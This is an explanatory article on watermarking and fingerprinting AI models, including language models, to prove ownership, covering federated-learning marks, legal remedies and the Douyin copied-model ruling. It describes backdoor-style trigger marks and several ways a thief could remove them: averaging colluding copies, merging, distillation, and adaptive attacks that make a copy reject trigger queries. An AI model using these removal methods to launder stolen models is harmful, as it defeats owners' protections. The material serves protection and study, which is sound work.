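Suppose the company also sells a model that sorts scans into ten types of tissue. It has trained this model to give secret labels to 100 triggers, and a rival's model gives the same label for 40 of them. A model that was not copied should match about 10, since it has one chance in ten on each. *FedIPR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports matches of 9 to 11 per cent for counterfeit triggers on a ten-class model.

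The probability that an innocent model matches at least 40 is

Σ<sub>j=40</sub><sup>100</sup> C(100, *j*) × 0.1<sup>*j*</sup> × 0.9<sup>100−*j*</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−15</sup>

This is well below 10<sup>−13</sup>, so luck is not a believable explanation. But the calculation assumes that the company fixed the triggers and labels before it saw the rival's model and kept them secret. It also assumes that the 100 triggers are independent. If they were ten near-copies of each of ten pictures, the test would be closer to matching four out of ten, which happens by chance more than once in 100 tries.

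The one-in-ten chance is also an assumption. Liu and colleagues found that the highest match rate among several innocent ten-class models was 10 per cent under one scheme but 28 per cent under another. At 28 per cent, an innocent model would match 40 or more triggers about 6 times in 1,000. The company should therefore test its triggers on models it knows to be innocent.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of classes. The tumour detector has only two, so a model that was not copied would match about 50 of 100 triggers by chance. The rival's model would have to match 88 to give as much evidence of copying as 40 matches would with ten classes.

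### Finding out whose copy leaked

If all three hospitals' copies have the same mark, a leaked file shows only that the model came from the company. A different 40-bit mark for each hospital would also show whose copy it was. Suppose the leaked file matches 39 bits of the third hospital's mark and about half the bits of each of the other two marks. An unmarked file would have about a 4 in 100 billion chance of matching at least 39 bits of the third hospital's mark. An intruder might still have stolen the file from that hospital, so the contract should make each hospital responsible for its own copy.

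During federated learning, the server can add these marks before it sends the model out. *FedTracker* (2022) uses one common watermark to show ownership and a separate mark for each participant. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (2024), a survey, describes FedCIP, which changes the mark each training period. A participant who misses a period has a copy without that period's mark. This narrows down the suspects when some participants miss periods, but the three hospitals would probably take part in every one.

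Two hospitals could defeat a simple scheme by comparing their copies. The files differ only in their marks, so subtracting one from the other reveals the marked weights. If a weight is 0.51 in the first hospital's copy and 0.49 in the second's, both can change it to 0.50. The company can make this harder by letting the marks overlap. In the table, a plus means that the company raised a group of weights slightly, and a minus means that it lowered them.

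| Group of weights | First hospital | Second hospital | Third hospital | Average of first and second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | − | + |
| B | + | − | + | 0 |
| C | − | + | + | 0 |

The first two hospitals can see that their copies differ in groups B and C, but they can't see that group A carries a mark. If they average their copies, the plus in group A remains and identifies them both, since the third hospital has a minus there. If all three hospitals work together, they can find every group and erase these marks. But they couldn't find an ownership mark by comparing copies, because it is the same in all of them.

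### Marks from several training partners

Hospitals that help to train the detector may want to add their own marks. *Federated Learning with Privacy-preserving and Model IP-right-protection*, by Yang, Huang and colleagues, gives three reasons for protecting ownership in such projects: tracing faults to whoever caused them, preventing plagiarism and recognising each participant's contribution. But *FLClear* (2025) points out that no single participant controls the training. A hospital's mark therefore has to survive when its weights are averaged with everyone else's.

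Suppose the first hospital needs a certain weight to be positive, and the weight is now −0.1. The hospital changes it to 0.5, while the other two leave it alone. The first hospital counts for one tenth of the average, so the new value is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.04. If the first hospital sets the weight to 0.5 again in the next round and the others leave it at −0.04, the average is 0.05 − 0.036 = 0.014. The weight is then positive, so the mark is in place. If the second hospital needed the same weight to be negative, the two would keep reversing each other's changes.

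FedIPR lets each participant embed a secret string of bits and a secret set of triggers. Li and colleagues tested it with 5, 10 and 20 participants and could read nearly all the bits as long as the marks fitted into the weights set aside for them. One network had 896 such weights, enough for ten participants with 89 bits each. When the marks did not fit, they conflicted, and the share of correct bits fell to between 71 and 80 per cent. Even that can be strong evidence, because the probability that an unmarked model would match at least 300 of 400 bits is only about 10<sup>−24</sup>.

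The triggers worked about 98 to 99.9 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues report that accuracy fell by no more than 2 per cent, although in one of their results it fell from 76.5 to 74.3 per cent. Marks in the weights caused most of the loss, and triggers alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Because triggers are backdoors, a server that defends against backdoors also weakens the triggers. When the server combined updates with a trimmed mean, only 63 per cent of the triggers worked, but at least 97 per cent of the bits in the weights survived. The company would have to choose between the strongest defence against tampering and the most reliable triggers.

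*Class-Hidden Client-Side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to mark a model without changing its usual answers. One participant temporarily adds an extra category to the model and trains it to put marked pictures there. Before sending its update to the server, the participant removes the part of the model that produces this category and keeps it secret. To check a suspect model later, a neutral body reattaches this part and sees whether the model puts marked pictures in the extra category.

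In tests with 100 participants, this method detected the mark every time and lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.29 per cent, compared with 1.2 to 1.8 per cent for FedIPR. It added about a tenth of a second to each round of training, while FedIPR added more than 100 seconds. But the participant has to scale up its update so that the mark survives, as the attackers described by Bagdasaryan and colleagues did, and a server that screens updates might reject the scaled-up one.

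Chen and colleagues also admit that their method can't establish a unique owner. Other participants can add marks of their own, and the model will then respond to those as well. A mark may show that a hospital took part in the training, but not how much of the model it owns. The company and the hospitals should settle this in their contract before they start.

### Whether a thief can remove the mark

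The 2025 survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* lists further training, quantisation, pruning (removing less important weights) and merging as changes that a mark should survive. People often make these changes for ordinary reasons, so a thief could erase a mark without intending to.

How well a mark survives further training depends partly on where it is in the model. In Li and colleagues' tests, marks in the weights that rescale each layer's numbers were still fully readable after 50 passes of further training, but marks in the main image-processing weights faded badly. More than 90 per cent of the triggers in those tests still worked. *CTCC* (2025), a trigger scheme for language models, generally held up well, but its success rate fell to 41 per cent after Llama 2 was further trained on 52,000 examples.

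Pruning seems less of a threat to image models. The detection rate for FedIPR's triggers stayed above 90 per cent until the researchers had removed about 60 per cent of the weights, and Chen and colleagues' mark survived the removal of 90 per cent of the weights.

Merging combines the weights of two models with the same architecture, often by averaging them. Suppose the total that encodes one bit of the mark is 0.2 in the company's model and −0.4 in another model. The average is −0.1, so the bit changes from 1 to 0. According to *EverTracer* (2025), a thief can erase embedded marks this way and also get a more versatile model. In the paper's own tests, its proposed scheme resisted merging better than competing schemes did.

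Distillation, in which a thief trains a new model to imitate the original, is harder to guard against. The imitation has entirely new weights, so any bits stored in the original's weights don't carry over. A trigger carries over only if the imitation learns it from the thief's training data. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes PROSE, which ties its mark to a subject area, school mathematics in the distillation tests. The imitation could inherit the mark even if only a small share of the thief's questions were about that subject. Five earlier schemes failed in every distillation test.

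PROSE also recognised marked models in all 57 tests of other changes and did not flag any of three unmarked models. But three is far too few to show that it rarely flags unmarked models, because a method that wrongly flagged 60 per cent of them would still flag none of the three about 6 per cent of the time.

A thief who knows how the marks work is even more dangerous. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports attacks designed for particular schemes, which defeated most existing ones almost every time while barely reducing the model's usefulness. For example, some schemes use triggers that look like strings of random words, and a thief can make the copy reject such questions. A rival imaging firm could likewise make its copy reject any picture that doesn't look like a scan.

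On this evidence, the company can expect a mark to catch a careless thief but shouldn't count on catching a skilled one.

### Accusing an innocent developer

The company making the accusation may be dishonest. A crude way to cheat is to search a competitor's finished model for something that looks like a mark, or to add a new mark to a copy of it. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a court might then be unable to tell who marked the model. If each developer publishes a timestamped cryptographic commitment to its model and marks, the court can see whose came first.

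Liu and colleagues found that a dishonest company can get around the timestamp by altering images so that many separately trained models will misread them in the same way. The company registers the images as triggers, waits for a competitor to release a model, and then accuses the competitor of theft. It needs similar training data but doesn't need to know anything about the competitor's model in advance.

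Independently trained ten-class models matched 94 to 99 per cent of these triggers under three of the schemes tested. Amazon's commercial face-analysis service matched 68 per cent, which was enough for a false accusation to succeed under every scheme tested. The probability of 3 × 10<sup>−15</sup> would not apply in such a case, because it assumes an innocent model matches only one label in ten.

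A court could demand more matches, but a thief could then escape by damaging the mark slightly. *FIT-Print* (2025) proposes a new type of fingerprint to prevent false claims, and *iSeal* (2025) protects its marks with a secret key so that nobody can claim a model by guessing. A court could also have a neutral expert try the accuser's triggers on several models known not to be copies. If those models match too, a match is not evidence that the accused model was stolen.

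### What the law protects

A convincing match shows only that one model came from another. To win in court, the company also needs a legal right that the copying violated.

Trade-secret law is the most obvious source of legal help. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, protect information that is valuable because it is secret, if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The company could cite encrypted files, limited access and confidentiality agreements as evidence of those steps. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are turning to these lawsuits partly because other intellectual property law gives their technology relatively little protection.

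Both laws generally let people reverse-engineer something they lawfully hold, unless a contract forbids it. Without such a clause, a hospital with a readable copy could argue that it was entitled to take the detector apart and learn how it works. The company's contract should therefore forbid copying the detector, reverse-engineering it and training an imitation on its answers. The contract could also let the company test the hospital's other models for its marks.

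A contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a hospital employee publishes the weights, the company can sue the hospital for breaking the contract. It would have a much weaker case against strangers who download the file, because they never signed anything and the weights may no longer count as secret.

It can also be hard to prove who was responsible. On 15 June 2026, a US federal judge dismissed a trade-secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), xAI failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate its secrets. If a radiologist took the detector's weights to a rival imaging firm, the tumour company might have to prove what the firm did as well as what the radiologist took.

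Copyright would be more useful against strangers because it doesn't depend on secrecy or a contract. It can cover the code that runs the detector, but whether it covers the weights is unsettled. It may not, because copyright protects human expression and a training program calculates the weights automatically. The company could reply that its engineers chose the scans, the architecture and the training settings.

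Two lawyers writing about Chinese law, 吴 and 郑 (2026), explain in *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* that copyright covers only how code or data is expressed, not the ideas and content. They therefore see trade secrets as an increasingly important form of protection, though its limits for AI are unclear. They cite a Chinese case as showing that an algorithm can be a trade secret even if it uses existing models. That would help a company that built its detector on a public architecture.

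### A ruling on a copied model

A Chinese court has decided a case about a copied model. In June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched a filter that turns people's faces into manga characters. Douyin had trained its model on artists' drawings and matching pictures of real people. Less than two months later, another company, Yiruike, launched a similar filter, and Douyin sued it for copying the model's structure and parameters.

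The Beijing Intellectual Property Court considered whether Yiruike was likely to have had access to the model, how similar the two models were and whether Yiruike had developed its own. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the models were nearly identical in their architecture and the data in their convolutional layers. Yiruike produced no evidence of substantial differences. The court concluded that Yiruike had very probably used Douyin's model directly, and on 31 March 2025 it upheld the lower court's ruling against Yiruike.

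Douyin won under the general clause of China's unfair-competition law, not under copyright. The court reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained a competitive advantage from it, and that a rival could not simply take that advantage. The Supreme People's Court included the decision in the example cases it publishes to make rulings more consistent (National Law Review, *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, 2025). The Beijing court also chose it as one of ten significant cases (Cao, *Beijing intellectual property court highlights landmark cases to bolster tech innovation*, 2026). There appears to be no comparable US or EU ruling on copied weights yet.

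The court compared the models to reach its decision, and neither account mentions a watermark. Comparing weights makes sense for direct copying, since two networks trained separately are very unlikely to end up with the same weights. A watermark is more useful earlier, when the tumour company can see only a rival's answers and needs grounds to ask a court for the weights. If the rival had distilled the detector instead of copying the file, comparing the weights wouldn't help. The company would have to rely on its contract, any records of the rival's queries and any watermark that survived distillation.
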